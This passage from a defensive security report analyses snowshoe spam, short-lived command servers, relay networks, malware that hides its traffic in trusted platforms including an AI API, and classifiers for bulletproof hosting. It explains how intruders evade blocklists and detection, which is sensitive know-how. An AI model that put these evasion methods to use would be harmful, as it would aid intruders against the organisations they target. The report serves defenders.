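If 20 domains allow the same range and 15 of them are on blocklists, its toxicity is 0.75, and the other five domains come under suspicion before they have sent anything. A domain's highest toxicity score was the classifier's most useful feature. The classifier caught 74% of spam domains with a single DNS lookup, while wrongly flagging under 1% of the others. It caught 85% when it also used the surge of DNS queries that a mailing causes. Of the spam domains it caught with the lookup alone, it flagged 70% before the Spamhaus or SURBL blocklists did, and 30% of them over a day earlier.

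False alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, where spam was more common. The researchers kept only clear cases, about 40,000 of 1.4 million domains, and 6% of these were spam, against about 1.5% of the full set. In one version of the test, the classifier caught 1,716 of 2,392 spam domains and wrongly flagged 210 of 37,832 others. At the same rates, it would correctly flag about 15,000 domains in the full set and wrongly flag about 7,700, so about a third of the flagged domains would not be spam. A filter that only adds a few points, like SURFnet's, can tolerate this better than one that blocks outright.

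### What has changed since

Mail companies now count messages by domain as well as by IP address. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who emails personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or a DKIM signature, which shows cryptographically that the domain's owner sent the message. Anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day needs both, plus DMARC, a record that tells receivers what to do with messages that fail the checks. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in May 2025, and Google tightened its enforcement that November.

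Snowshoe senders can comply, since many were publishing SPF records long before the requirements. But every message from a large sender now has to carry a domain that the mail company can verify and count. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail counts messages from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Moving to new addresses doesn't reset this. One million messages spread over a little more than 200 domains would still keep each domain below the threshold of 5,000, though Gmail also tracks volume and user feedback for every domain and address.

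IPv6, the newer kind of address, makes it pointless to count by single address. The smallest block a customer normally gets is a /64, which contains about 18 quintillion addresses. Spamhaus (2011) warned that a spammer could use a different address for every message. The CSS now lists IPv6 addresses in blocks of at least a /64, while its IPv4 listings still cover single addresses.

Shared addresses cause the opposite problem, because one sender's spam can damage the reputation of everyone else using the address. Gmail also applies a single quota to all of them. The same is true of the websites that spam links to. Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* (2026) ranks Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other companies' websites, first among larger networks, with 475,064 hosts of spammed content or spambots between March and May 2026. One of Amazon's networks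 had 18,047 such hosts in a quarter, up 31% from the quarter before, but they were spread among almost 20 million addresses.

Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity* (2026) counts 3.56 million domains that three blocklists reported for spam from March to May 2026, 7% more than in the previous quarter. The domains were on 4,264 hosting networks. These totals don't separate snowshoe spam from other kinds, so they can't be used to update Cisco's 15% figure.

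Comparitech's *How Spammers Are Hiding Behind Google and the New York Times* describes a recent case in which 12,704 servers behind links in spam emails were spread across 412 hosting providers in 55 countries. The average was about 31 servers per provider, and HostPapa, which had the most, had only 5% of the total. Of the addresses that Comparitech sampled, 89% had no record of abuse on AbuseIPDB, a site where people report bad addresses. This may show that spreading works, but the servers hosted web pages and may not have sent any mail, so fewer people would have had a reason to report them. All the pages loaded a style file from the same path, and Comparitech found the servers by searching for that path. Comparitech believes that one managed operation ran them, although separate operators with the same toolkit could have left the same trace.

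### What it costs the sender and the neighbours

In 2009, Spamhaus quoted a seller's offer of nine /24 blocks at five or more providers, with bandwidth for 8 million messages per block per day, for $70,875 a month. That is about $31 per address, or about $33 per million messages at full capacity for 30 days. Van der Toorn and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 per million spam messages, which a customer would have paid when using about an eighth of the package's capacity.

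At full capacity, each address would send 31,250 messages a day, compared with 244 in the example. This volume could still escape notice if it were spread across many mail providers, since each provider can count only the messages it receives. If each address sent only 244 messages a day in total, 4,096 addresses at the same price would cost $126,000 a month and deliver about 30 million messages, or $4,200 per million. Snowshoe senders therefore have good reason to send from each address to many mail providers, which also gives a blocklist with spamtraps in many places a better chance of catching them.

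The customer also carried much of the risk of blocklisting, because the seller replaced blocked ranges only after at least 60 days, and in some cases only if Spamhaus had listed them.

New addresses and domains also take time to become useful. Google advises senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly, because it may limit mail from senders whose volume jumps suddenly. Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)*, the current page for the renamed list, recommends setting up new addresses at least 30 days before the first mailing. An honest company does this once, but a snowshoe sender has to repeat it for every replacement or accept that more of its mail will be blocked. The list normally holds 2 to 4 million entries and gains 300,000 to 400,000 a day, so entries last about five to 13 days on average.

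Uninvolved neighbours can also end up on Spamhaus's SBLCSS list. In *Spamhaus SBLCSS*, a discussion among users of the cloud company Linode, one customer complains that the list repeatedly included addresses of servers that couldn't send email at all. This is one person's account, and the listings may have had a cause other than a neighbour's behaviour. Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus rolls out anti-snowshoe filters* (2009) advised honest companies to avoid being mistaken for snowshoe senders by sending from one or two real domains with a web presence, not from dozens of obscure ones.

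According to Spamhaus Technology's *Additional protection with an expanding Email Spam IPs Dataset* (2022), Spamhaus planned to add about 1.5 million entries to the list at roughly 50,000 a day, so that mistakes would show up early. After it had added about 1.4 million, users reported false positives. Spamhaus stopped, spent a month revising its rules and restarted with just over 900,000.

In August 2025, the list wrongly included the servers behind the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators. In *FYI*, a post to that mailing list, Levine (2025) said he was surprised because the error rate is "quite low" and he had not seen such a mistake for some time. But at 300,000 new entries a day, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 300 wrong listings a day.

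## Short-lived servers and redirectors in intrusions

An intruder in a company's network may need only a few addresses, while a snowshoe sender needs thousands, but the intruder has to keep them working for weeks or months. Malware on the company's computers regularly contacts a control server, which sends commands and collects stolen files. If the malware connected directly, the company's logs would show the server's address, and one complaint to its hosting provider could end the operation.

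### Why only the front server is lost

Many intruders therefore put a redirector, a cheap server that only forwards traffic, between the victim and their control server, as yalishanda's front servers did for his customers. The redirector hides the control server from investigators and from the scanners that constantly probe the internet. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a common tool that sets up this forwarding for Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program that criminals also use.

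When the company notices the malware, its logs contain only the redirector's address. It can block that address or complain to the host, which switches the redirector off. The intruder then rents another and points the same domain at it, or the malware tries the next address on a built-in list. Recorded Future found that the malware of BlueAlpha, a Russian state group that mainly targets Ukraine, often has many such fallbacks. The control server keeps running throughout and retains its list of infected machines and any data it has collected.

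The redirector's host is better placed than the victim to trace an intrusion because it can see where the traffic goes next, though that may be another redirector. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from nine other countries, advises the most threatened organisations to use NetFlow for this. NetFlow records show which addresses exchanged traffic, but not what they sent. A host that shuts the redirector down at once stops the harm but can no longer watch its traffic.

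### How long control servers last

Censys, a company that scans the public internet, used its daily scans from April 2025 to measure how long the control servers of two programs stayed online. According to its *2025 State of the Internet*, half of the Cobalt Strike servers disappeared within five days, but a quarter lasted 19 days or more, which raised the average to 11.2 days. Servers for Viper, a less common program, lasted 17.4 days on average, with a median of 18.5.

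Hardly any Viper server lasted about 18 days, though. Nearly half of the servers answered on one port (a numbered channel for connections) and lasted 6.8 days on average. Another 45% answered on a different port, and almost all of those were online for the entire month. Censys does not explain the difference.

The study covered only April, so it could not record a lifetime longer than 30 days, and it understates the lifetimes of servers that appeared in March or stayed up into May. Scans also miss control servers that are well hidden behind redirectors, so the figures cover only exposed ones, whose operators may be less careful. Some of the servers counted probably belonged to legitimate security testers.

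A control program can also stop responding while its operator keeps the server. Cobalt Strike's malware contains a number, called a watermark, that is thought to identify the buyer's licence. When Censys timed how long the same watermark remained at an address, the median for Cobalt Strike servers rose from four days to six.

ITPro's *Botnets live long and prosper, despite cyber security efforts* (2015) reports a much longer average lifetime for control servers of 38 days, measured by the internet provider Level 3 in early 2015. The difference doesn't prove that control servers have become shorter-lived, because a study with a 30-day ceiling could not produce an average of 38 days. The servers Level 3 tracked also often went offline because their owners had updated or patched them, which suggests that many were hacked machines.

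### Where control servers are

Spamhaus (2026) identified 14,952 botnet control servers between January and June 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. Four large cloud providers (Alibaba, Amazon, Tencent and Microsoft) hosted 1,397 of them, or about 9%. Four companies known for inexpensive virtual servers (DigitalOcean, Contabo, Hetzner and OVH) hosted 1,806, or 12%. Another 10% were at Stark Industries, Virtualine and Aeza, which Recorded Future classes as enablers of cybercrime.

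These shares are minimums for each type of host because Spamhaus names only the 20 networks with the most control servers, which together held 48% of the total. The other control servers were on networks with no more than 155 each. The counts also don't account for network size, so DigitalOcean, with 1,017 control servers, ranks above Stark Industries, with 931.

Spamhaus also counts the control servers that were active at each network. Rearranging the formula for Funnull's addresses gives a rough lifetime:

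average lifetime ≈ active servers / new servers per day

| Network | New servers, January–June 2026 | Active servers | Implied average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 1,017 | 77 | 14 days |
| Alibaba | 588 | 71 | 22 days |
| Contabo | 374 | 14 | 7 days |
| Amazon | 335 | 41 | 22 days |
| Hetzner | 260 | 15 | 10 days |
| Microsoft | 172 | 25 | 26 days |

The estimate assumes that new servers appeared at a steady rate and that the active count is a snapshot, though Spamhaus does not give the snapshot's date. It is too unstable to rank the companies, since the same calculation for the previous six months gives 45 days for Contabo instead of seven. But it suggests that servers last one to a few weeks. It also uses different data than the Censys study and has no 30-day ceiling.

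The programs in use have changed since that study. Spamhaus found 68% fewer Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, while Sliver, a free alternative, moved into first place with a 58% increase. Censys did not measure how long Sliver servers stayed online.

State-backed groups rent from many of the same companies. Recorded Future found Russian groups at DigitalOcean, OVH, Hetzner and The Constant Company, which runs the low-cost cloud Vultr. It says they preferred well-known providers where they could set up servers quickly. They often abandoned servers after a short time or changed their role. Chinese, North Korean and Iranian groups also used some of these companies. Recorded Future doesn't report what percentage of state groups' infrastructure was on such hosts.

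### Relay networks

Some intruders now use shared networks of redirectors instead of renting them one at a time. In May 2024 the Google-owned security company Mandiant described some of these as operational relay box (ORB) networks. They consist of rented virtual servers, hijacked home routers and other internet-connected devices, or a mixture of both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection*, the administrators of an ORB network contract out access to several espionage groups, which use the network temporarily and don't control it.

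Dark Reading's *Chinese 'ORB' Networks Conceal APTs, Render Static IoCs Irrelevant* reports Mandiant's description of how these networks route traffic. An intruder logs in through a rented server in China or Hong Kong. The traffic passes through relays elsewhere in the world and leaves through an exit relay, often in the victim's region, so the connection looks local. The networks' administrators add and remove devices every month or every few months and compete over how quickly they can do it.

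A hosting company can switch off a rented relay server, but the owner of a hijacked router usually has no idea that it is forwarding someone else's traffic. Blocking the router can also cut off its owner's household, as Team Cymru's *An Introduction to Operational Relay Box (ORB) Networks* points out. But an operator can lose a hijacked router without warning when its owner updates or replaces it.

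The two kinds are often combined. FLORAHOX, one of the networks Mandiant described, sent traffic through hijacked routers, rented servers and the anonymity network Tor. It used rented servers as control systems, according to *FLORAHOX Activity* (2025), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

Two years after Mandiant's account, NCSC and its partners said they believed that most China-linked groups were using relay networks made up mainly of hijacked devices. Rented servers were typically the entry points to these networks. The agencies describe the move to relay networks as a major shift away from infrastructure that each group obtained for itself, and say there is evidence that Chinese security companies build and maintain the networks. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024 and was run by the company Integrity Technology Group.

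The shift is not complete. Recorded Future still found relay networks of rented servers in 2025, as well as Chinese groups' control servers at commercial hosts. One rented network, SPACEHOP, had been active since at least 2019, although its individual addresses probably changed every few months. In 2025 a Chinese group used it to probe Vietnamese maritime organisations while the Vietnamese coast guard was visiting Indonesia.

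Takedowns have had a similar effect on networks of hijacked devices. Authorities disrupted several in 2024, including Raptor Train, and the US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group in January 2025. Recorded Future says these actions hurt the networks, but it saw many similar networks appear during 2025.

Researchers have since found others. *LapDogs*, from Singapore's telecoms regulator IMDA, describes a network that has been hijacking home and small-office devices since September 2023. The security company SecurityScorecard traced more than 1,000 infected devices in it. Cisco Talos' *Winning 54% of the time* reports that a China-linked group, UAT-7810, is breaking into unpatched Ruckus and ASUS routers to expand the relay networks it runs for other groups.

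### What defenders track instead

Blocklists of intruders' addresses work badly when the addresses last only days. In the Censys data, about three quarters of Cobalt Strike servers would be gone 19 days after they appeared, so a warning that took three weeks to write would come too late for most of them.

Domains used by the password-stealing program Lumma were even shorter-lived. Recorded Future published four examples in March 2026, each used for no more than five days and last seen between July and September 2025. It was too late to block them, but a company could still search its old logs for them to find out whether it had been infected.

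NCSC and its partners therefore recommend data feeds that update automatically, which can still catch a server that lasts a week. They say fixed blocklists will be "less effective" against relay networks. Mandiant went further and suggested no longer treating attackers' addresses as lasting evidence, according to Dark Reading. The agencies' position fits the measurements better, since a quarter of the Cobalt Strike servers were online for at least 19 days.

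IP addresses are also weaker evidence of who is responsible. Several groups can route traffic through the same exit of a relay network, so an address that one group used last month may be used in another group's attack today. Mandiant's Michael Raggi told Dark Reading that defenders can establish only that a group used a particular network during a particular period.

Defenders look instead for features that stay the same when a server's address changes. A server usually returns identifying text, called a banner, when another computer connects to it, and a certificate if the connection is encrypted. If several of an intruder's servers return the same unusual banner or certificate, a scan of the whole internet may find others, including some that the intruder has not used yet. SecurityScorecard traced LapDogs through certificates that its malware created on each device. Every certificate was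 different, but all contained false details that the researchers could search for.

Traffic between devices can also reveal a relay network. Team Cymru gives the example of two similar home routers in Norway and Kenya that communicate directly. The reason may be innocent, such as file sharing, but many unlikely connections can help researchers map the relays.

Features that many intruders share are less useful for identifying them. Recorded Future found that about half of the Cobalt Strike servers with customised traffic settings imitated jQuery, a piece of code on millions of ordinary websites. Both criminals and state groups used those settings, so the settings help investigators find control servers but not identify who runs them. Some watermarks are also too widely shared to identify an intruder. Censys found several on more than 100 servers each, often because people had used cracked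 copies of Cobalt Strike.

Defenders can also track hosting companies. *Middle East Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2026) counted more than 1,350 active control servers at 98 providers in the region over three months, and argues that watching providers lets defenders act before an attack. This is practical for a small host with few honest customers, but not for DigitalOcean or Amazon.

Organisations can rely less on these lists by controlling who can connect to their systems. NCSC and its partners suggest that companies learn what normal connections to their remote-access systems look like, and consider whether they expect any from home broadband addresses. Larger organisations can accept connections only from approved addresses. This blocks unknown relays, however new, but is awkward for employees who travel or work from home.

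### What replacement costs the intruder

Rent is a small part of the burden of replacing servers. MaxiDed's median price for an ordinary virtual server was $25 a month. An intruder who replaced a redirector every 11 days and paid for a full month each time would rent 33 servers a year for about $825. Accounts obtained by fraud could cost less. But each replacement also requires a new account, a payment and a sign-up that a provider may refuse or later connect to the intruder's other purchases.

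Setting up each server by hand also takes time. A script is faster but tends to configure every server the same way. Recorded Future describes a North Korean group, TAG-163, whose servers commonly showed the default page of Microsoft's web server software. The group hosted most of them at one provider, Evoxt, and registered its domains through one company. Each feature is common by itself, but together they considerably narrow the search for the group's servers. Replacing the servers more often without changing this pattern would give researchers more examples of it.

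Domains are easier to replace than servers. Recorded Future linked 759 domains but only 54 servers to another North Korean group, PurpleAlpha, in 2025, or about 14 domains per server. If the group added servers evenly through the year, it added about one a week. PurpleAlpha relied heavily on free services that let it create many subdomains, so it probably paid nothing for many of these domains.

Groups that share a relay network split the cost of replacing its relays. An operator that hijacks routers pays no rent for them, but still has to find vulnerable devices and replace those it loses. A distinctive certificate on the shared relays, however, can expose the connections of every group that uses the network, even if it doesn't show which group made them.

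## Trusted cloud and software platforms used as cover

Some intruders avoid the work of replacing redirectors by sending their traffic through a service that the victim's staff may already use, such as Google Drive, GitHub or Telegram. They open an account there, and their malware reads and writes data through it as an ordinary program could. They rent no server for this, and the victim's logs show only a connection to the platform. Security researchers call the practice "living off trusted sites". It differs from Funnull's renting of cloud addresses because the platform itself runs the service under its own domain name.

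### Why defenders can't block the names

Blocking drive.google.com at a company's firewall would also cut off staff from their own files. Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) points out that publishers of blocklists have the same problem on a larger scale, because listing a widely used service would disrupt every subscriber. Because of encryption, a company that doesn't decrypt its staff's traffic can see that a computer contacted Google Sheets, but not which spreadsheet it opened or whose account it used.

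Defenders also cannot trace the intruder through the certificate or domain registration, as they might with a rented server, because both belong to the platform. Investigators therefore depend more on malware samples and the traces the malware leaves on infected computers.

Some platforms also run customers' programs or relay their traffic. A serverless function is a short program that a cloud company runs on request, without the customer renting a server. A tunnelling service gives a computer elsewhere a public name on the service's domain and forwards visitors to it. The tunnel hides that computer, but the intruder still needs a machine. Recorded Future found only one instance of malware that used a serverless platform.

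Intruders also have to work within the limits of the service. A shared spreadsheet can carry messages, but it can't send spam or flood a website with traffic, so anyone who wants to do either still needs servers.

### What intruders use platforms for

Many attacks start with a small program that downloads the rest of what it needs. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yao, Fuller and colleagues, 2023) examines a malware sample called Zusy that used no server of its own and fetched the settings for a cryptocurrency miner from a post on Pastebin, a text-sharing site. The post's view count suggested at most 796 victims. APT41, a Chinese espionage group, has distributed several kinds of malware through free web hosting services since August 2024, according to IMDA's *APT41 Recent Activities*.

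Attackers can also host phishing pages on a platform's own domain. Microsoft's Azure lets customers put a web application at a name of their choice under azurewebsites.net, so visitors see an address ending in a domain that Microsoft owns. The LOTS Project, a public catalogue of abused trusted sites, lists the domain as used for phishing but names no particular campaign. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* documents a related practice, in which attackers used other companies' hosting services to store PDF files containing malicious links. The paper identified 54 such services and found files still online at 38 of them.

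Other malware receives its commands through a trusted platform. In late October 2024, Google found a hacked government website spreading malware that APT41 was using against other government bodies (Paganini, 2025, *China-linked APT41 used Google Calendar as C2 to control its TOUGHPROGRESS malware*). The malware communicated with its operators through Google Calendar events (Candid.Technology, *Chinese hackers are using Google Calendar to target governments*).

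Google's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes a similar program, GRIDTIDE, that took its commands from a Google Sheets spreadsheet. A suspected Chinese espionage group, which Google calls UNC2814, used it against telecoms companies and governments. The malware checked one cell every second for a command, ran any it found and replaced the command with a status report. It could also copy files into the cells below in 45 KB pieces. After 120 checks without a command, it waited five to ten minutes between checks, so an idle infected computer contacted Google Sheets only 144 to 288 times a day, too few for the volume alone to look suspicious.

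Sending out stolen data is simpler because the malware doesn't need a reply. Recorded Future gives the example of Snake Keylogger, which sends what it steals through Telegram's Bot API.

Intruders can also use a platform as a dead drop, a post or profile that contains only the current address of their control server. The malware reads the address and connects to the server directly. If a hosting company switches the server off, the intruders rent another and edit the post. The password-stealing program Vidar has read addresses from profiles on the social network Mastodon. Dead drops give less cover than a spreadsheet of commands, since the victim's logs still show the real server or its redirector.

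### An AI service as a message channel

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that exchanged messages with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building custom AI assistants. Microsoft's incident responders found it in July 2025 at an organisation where intruders, apparently spies, had been present for several months.

The malware contained a key to an OpenAI account, where the intruders left encrypted commands as messages. They used the description field of each assistant in the account to tell the malware whether to wait or collect a command. The malware ran the command on the infected computer, encrypted the result and posted it to the same account.

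OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used its models. Recorded Future had already noted in 2023 that any service with a public interface for reading and writing data could serve this purpose. OpenAI's service also provided cover, at least in companies whose own software regularly connects to it.

OpenAI disabled the key and the account. Microsoft also said the Assistants API was due to be retired in August 2026, which would close this channel but not others like it.

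### How common it is

Recorded Future's 2023 survey covered more than 400 malware families from 2021 and 2022, and 25% of them used legitimate internet services. The share was 37% among programs that steal passwords and other data, but only 15% among backdoors, which give intruders continuing access. Of the families that used such services, 47% sent stolen data to them, 29% exchanged commands through them, 27% delivered files from them and 24% used dead drops. Some families did several of these things.

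The survey left out ransomware and cryptocurrency miners, and mostly covered malware families that Recorded Future's own analysis system already recognised. It also couldn't establish a trend. An earlier study by the security company Anomali found in 2016 that 9% of malware could use legitimate services for control, but it counted individual samples instead of families, and one family can have thousands of samples.

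Yao and colleagues found better evidence of growth. In 3,000 random samples from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, the abuse of web applications had risen by 226% since 2020. They then added 7,000 samples that a security company already suspected. Of the combined 10,000 samples, 893 (about 9%), from 97 families, abused 29 web applications. That share can't be used as an estimate for malware in general, because the added samples weren't chosen at random.

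Georgia Tech's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), an announcement that shares its title with the 2023 study, reports that 8,906 of 100,000 malware samples (8.9%) used dead drops. In Recorded Future's survey, 25% of malware families abused services, and 24% of those used dead drops, or about 6% of all families. The increase is consistent with growing use of dead drops, but it could also come from counting samples instead of families.

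*Web of Shadows* (Allegretta, Siracusano et al., 2025) used data that 36 security vendors shared from 2020 to 2023 and found abuse on 22,000 domains of internet services. Most of it was to distribute malware, whereas the most common use in Recorded Future's survey was receiving stolen data. The difference may come from the data sources, since security vendors collect many of the links that victims click, while Recorded Future mainly looked at what malware does once it is running.

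Recorded Future (2025) adds that Russian groups turned to legitimate services in 2024 to evade detection.

### How platforms respond

Platforms do little to vet new accounts, according to Recorded Future's 2023 survey, and can rarely detect abuse when a person operates the account by hand. Many of the services are also free, so an intruder who loses an account loses little more than the time it takes to open another. Stricter sign-up checks would make accounts slower to replace, but they would have the same drawbacks for honest users as at cloud companies.

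A platform can scan what its users post, but a dead drop may look like a meaningless string of characters. Fuller, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a system called VADER that works out how a malware sample decodes its dead drops, then looks for other posts that decode to a server address in the same way. It extracted seven decoding methods and found 72 more dead drops on 11 platforms, an increase of 57.1%, which implies that about 126 were already known. The new ones led to 67 more control server addresses, and providers had taken down 43 of the dead drops by June 2025. One malware sample led to 13 previously unknown dead drops.

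The scan depends on somebody finding the malware first. Yao and colleagues measured an average of 253 days between the creation of malicious content on a platform and the malware's first upload to VirusTotal. Some of that time may have passed before any attack began, because an intruder can prepare a post or account long before using it. The figure excludes the time taken to remove the content. The Pastebin post that Zusy used was 21 days old when someone first uploaded the malware, and it stayed up for another 108 days.

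The clickbait PDFs stayed online for about five months on average, and attackers kept abusing the same hosting services for about nine. Rented control servers tend to last only one to a few weeks, though a PDF with a malicious link is easier to overlook. Allegretta and colleagues made a fairer comparison by repeatedly trying to download content from 33,876 recently reported malicious links. They found that content on internet services stayed available longer than content on malicious domains.

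Platforms often act on well-documented reports. Yao and colleagues gave providers proof identifying the exact account and content, and the providers removed half of the active malicious content, with replies about the rest still pending. Georgia Tech later put the share removed at 79.8%. By comparison, *ReDence* could confirm that hosting providers had removed 14% of reported scam sites.

When someone reported Vidar's use of profiles on Steam Community, the social network of the games company Valve, the platform decided that letting users share information in their profiles was more important than acting on the report.

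The response to GRIDTIDE was much more thorough. In February 2026 Google shut down every cloud project that the group controlled, disabled its accounts and cut off its access to Google Sheets. Google also confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries and notified them. Storing the spreadsheet that the malware used did not mean that Google knew its purpose. The malware was discovered on a victim's server, where security software noticed a program in a temporary folder opening a command shell with full administrator rights.

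The group also had other infrastructure, including many domains and a VPN that it appears to have used since July 2018. Google had to work with partners to disable these and expects the group to work hard to rebuild.

### What organisations can do

The simplest measure is to block platforms that the organisation doesn't use. For example, a company with no need for OpenAI's API could block it, which would have stopped SesameOp from receiving commands there.

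An organisation can try to allow only its own accounts on the platforms it does use. GRIDTIDE signed in with its operators' account, and SesameOp carried a key to an outside account, so a rule that checked accounts could have stopped both. However, the organisation usually has to decrypt traffic to check the account. Recorded Future recommends decryption but warns of privacy and compliance problems. The rule would also fail if the intruders had stolen one of the organisation's own accounts.

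Defenders can also look for programs that have no good reason to contact a platform. Google published a search that finds any program, other than four common browsers, that sends certain requests to Google Sheets. Microsoft published one that lists the programs contacting OpenAI's interface, with the number of devices and days for each. Neither company gives a false alarm rate. Google's search would also match legitimate software, such as a script that updates a sales spreadsheet every night.

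Microsoft's list of program names could miss SesameOp because it might show only a familiar developer tool, and it isn't unusual for one of those to contact OpenAI. Microsoft found the malware by looking for Visual Studio programs that had loaded unusual code.

Recorded Future suggests watching for sequences of events, such as a program contacting Telegram and then immediately connecting to an IP address. This works for dead drops, but it would not catch GRIDTIDE's or SesameOp's traffic with the platform each used, because both commands and results passed through that platform. Recorded Future therefore recommends combining network monitoring with checks of files and logs. The first clues in both the GRIDTIDE and SesameOp investigations came from activity inside the victim's network, which supports this advice.

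### Compared with resold servers

A platform account gives an intruder better cover than a rented server and is often free. But one company controls the account, its data and the logs of who used it. Google could close all of GRIDTIDE's spreadsheets at once, whereas MaxiDed's customers had servers at hundreds of providers, and each provider could shut down only the servers it hosted.

Intruders can reduce this risk by using several platforms. In Recorded Future's survey, 68.5% of the malware families that abused legitimate services used more than one. Vidar has kept its dead drops on TikTok, Mastodon, Telegram, Tumblr and Steam Community, so no single company could remove them all. The espionage group BlueBravo used Trello, Firebase and Dropbox, and later moved from Notion to Microsoft's OneDrive. Each company would see only the part of the operation on its own service.

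Some malware now keeps its dead drops on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together and no single company can edit. Netskope's *Blockchain Dead Drop Resolvers Explained* describes eight malware families that do this, including one from an August 2026 attack on npm, a widely used library of JavaScript code. The record may be impossible to remove, but it only points to a control server, which a hosting company can still switch off. Most office computers also have no reason to query a blockchain, so an organisation can block or investigate those connections more easily than visits to Google Drive.

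## Finding bulletproof resellers inside ordinary networks

When a bulletproof reseller rents from many hosting companies, none of them can see all its servers, so finding the reseller requires records such as WHOIS and passive DNS. Alrwais and colleagues built a classifier that uses these records to judge whether a range of addresses belongs to a bulletproof reseller. They classified ranges because whole networks are too large to block and single addresses are too easy to replace.

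### Building and filtering the list of blocks

The researchers first had to identify sub-allocated blocks. Only the North American registry's bulk records list the larger block that a smaller one came from. WHOIS also has a status field, but providers don't always fill it in correctly. The researchers arranged the blocks in a tree, with smaller blocks under the larger ones that contained them, and counted any block with a parent as a sub-allocation.

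They then kept only blocks with no smaller block inside them, so that websites in a customer's block would not also count towards the provider's larger block. A block also had to look like hosting, meaning that passive DNS showed more than ten names there and more than a quarter of its addresses in use. On an average day, about 192,000 of the 8.3 million sub-allocations (2.3%) passed.

The filter may miss much bulletproof hosting because it removes blocks whose servers have few domain names, such as control servers that malware contacts directly by IP address. Silent Push reports in a white paper that fewer than half of the nearly one million addresses it attributes to bulletproof hosts serve active websites. Most of the others support control servers, proxies or VPNs, which typically have no domain pointing to them.

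### Fourteen features

The researchers calculated 14 features for each remaining block. Eleven came from passive DNS, because a bulletproof host inside a legitimate network still needs domain names for its customers' phishing pages and redirectors.

| Data | Features | What the researchers expected in a bulletproof block |
|---|---|---|
| WHOIS | Block's size and age | Younger blocks, since holders move on |
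| Network reputation | BGP Ranking score of the provider's AS | A slightly worse score |
| Passive DNS: names | Number, age and daily turnover of names, and number of lookups | Customers who come and go quickly |
| Passive DNS: addresses | Number, age, daily turnover and time in use of addresses, two measures of how much of the block is in use, and the part of the block's life with DNS activity | Rotating addresses and few empty ones |

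The researchers divided several of the counts by the block's size or age so they could compare large and small blocks. For example, a block of eight addresses with six in use and a block of 256 with 192 in use both have 75% of their addresses in use.

Known cases clearly showed some of the expected patterns. Malicious blocks in the training data were about 1,000 days old on average, compared with 3,000 for clean ones. Every address was in use in 60% of the blocks listed as current in Spamhaus's register of spam operations. Bulletproof hosts have a reason to fill their blocks, since they earn money only from addresses in use and can't afford spare ones as an honest provider can.

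### Training and testing

The training set had 891 malicious blocks and 818 clean blocks belonging to the 100 most popular hosting companies. Of the malicious blocks, 876 came from the spam register and 15 from Spamhaus's list of address ranges under criminal control, so the classifier learned mostly from spammers' blocks.

The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees that each classify a block by its features. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The classifier detected 98% of the malicious blocks (its recall) and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones.

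It did much worse on examples from other sources. It caught 55% of blocks from the register's archived listings, although some of those blocks may have passed to honest customers. It flagged only seven (33%) of the 21 blocks in which the researchers had obtained addresses from bulletproof hosts. These 21 blocks are the most relevant examples for resold hosting, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 57%. Some of the misses may also have been reasonable, since honest customers may have held the other addresses in those blocks.

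A second version of the classifier, trained on fewer but cleaner examples of legitimate blocks, caught 14 of the 21. But when run on all the filtered blocks on one day in July 2016, it flagged about 40,000, twice as many as the first version. The researchers used the first version for the rest of their study because it produced fewer false positives.

That version still flagged 48 of the 112 blocks that the researchers had labelled clean. All 48 belonged to one cloud provider, LanLogic, and dated from 1997. The researchers suggest that blocks this old had probably hosted an abusive customer at some point.

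Across 25 WHOIS snapshots between December 2015 and August 2016, the classifier flagged about 39,000 blocks in 3,200 ASes. Fifty of those ASes accounted for more than half of the flagged blocks.

### How many of the flags were right

A 98% recall does not mean that 98% of the flagged blocks are malicious. That share also depends on how common malicious blocks are among those scanned:

share of flags that are right = (recall × m) / (recall × m + false positive rate × (1 − m))

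Suppose 1% of the 192,000 blocks, or 1,920, were malicious. The classifier would catch 1,882 of them, but it would also flag 1.6% of the other 190,080, or 3,041. Only 38% of its flags would be correct. In cross-validation, 98.5% of its flags were correct, but about half of the examples were malicious.

The classifier flagged about 10% of the blocks in each snapshot. If its test rates held, about 8.7% of the blocks were malicious and 85% of the flags were correct. These estimates are sensitive to the false positive rate. The classifier flagged 4.5% of the blocks that hosted popular websites, and the table shows the estimates if the false positive rate were 4.5% for all honest blocks.

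| Assumption | Malicious blocks | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% malicious, 1.6% false positives | 1,920 | 1,882 | 3,041 | 38% |
| 10% flagged, 1.6% false positives | 16,730 | 16,396 | 2,804 | 85% |
| 10% flagged, 4.5% false positives | 11,294 | 11,068 | 8,132 | 58% |

The 4.5% is probably too high. A few of the popular websites' names and addresses were on blocklists, so some of those flags may have been correct.

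The researchers also checked 20 flagged blocks by hand and found one mistake, which suggests 95% of the flags were right. But if the true figure were 85%, a sample of 20 would still contain at most one mistake nearly a fifth of the time. They also replaced any block they could not decide about. They counted a flag as correct if the block had hosted abuse at some point or contained hacked machines, so some of the 19 flags they counted as correct may have been on victims of abuse rather than bulletproof hosts.

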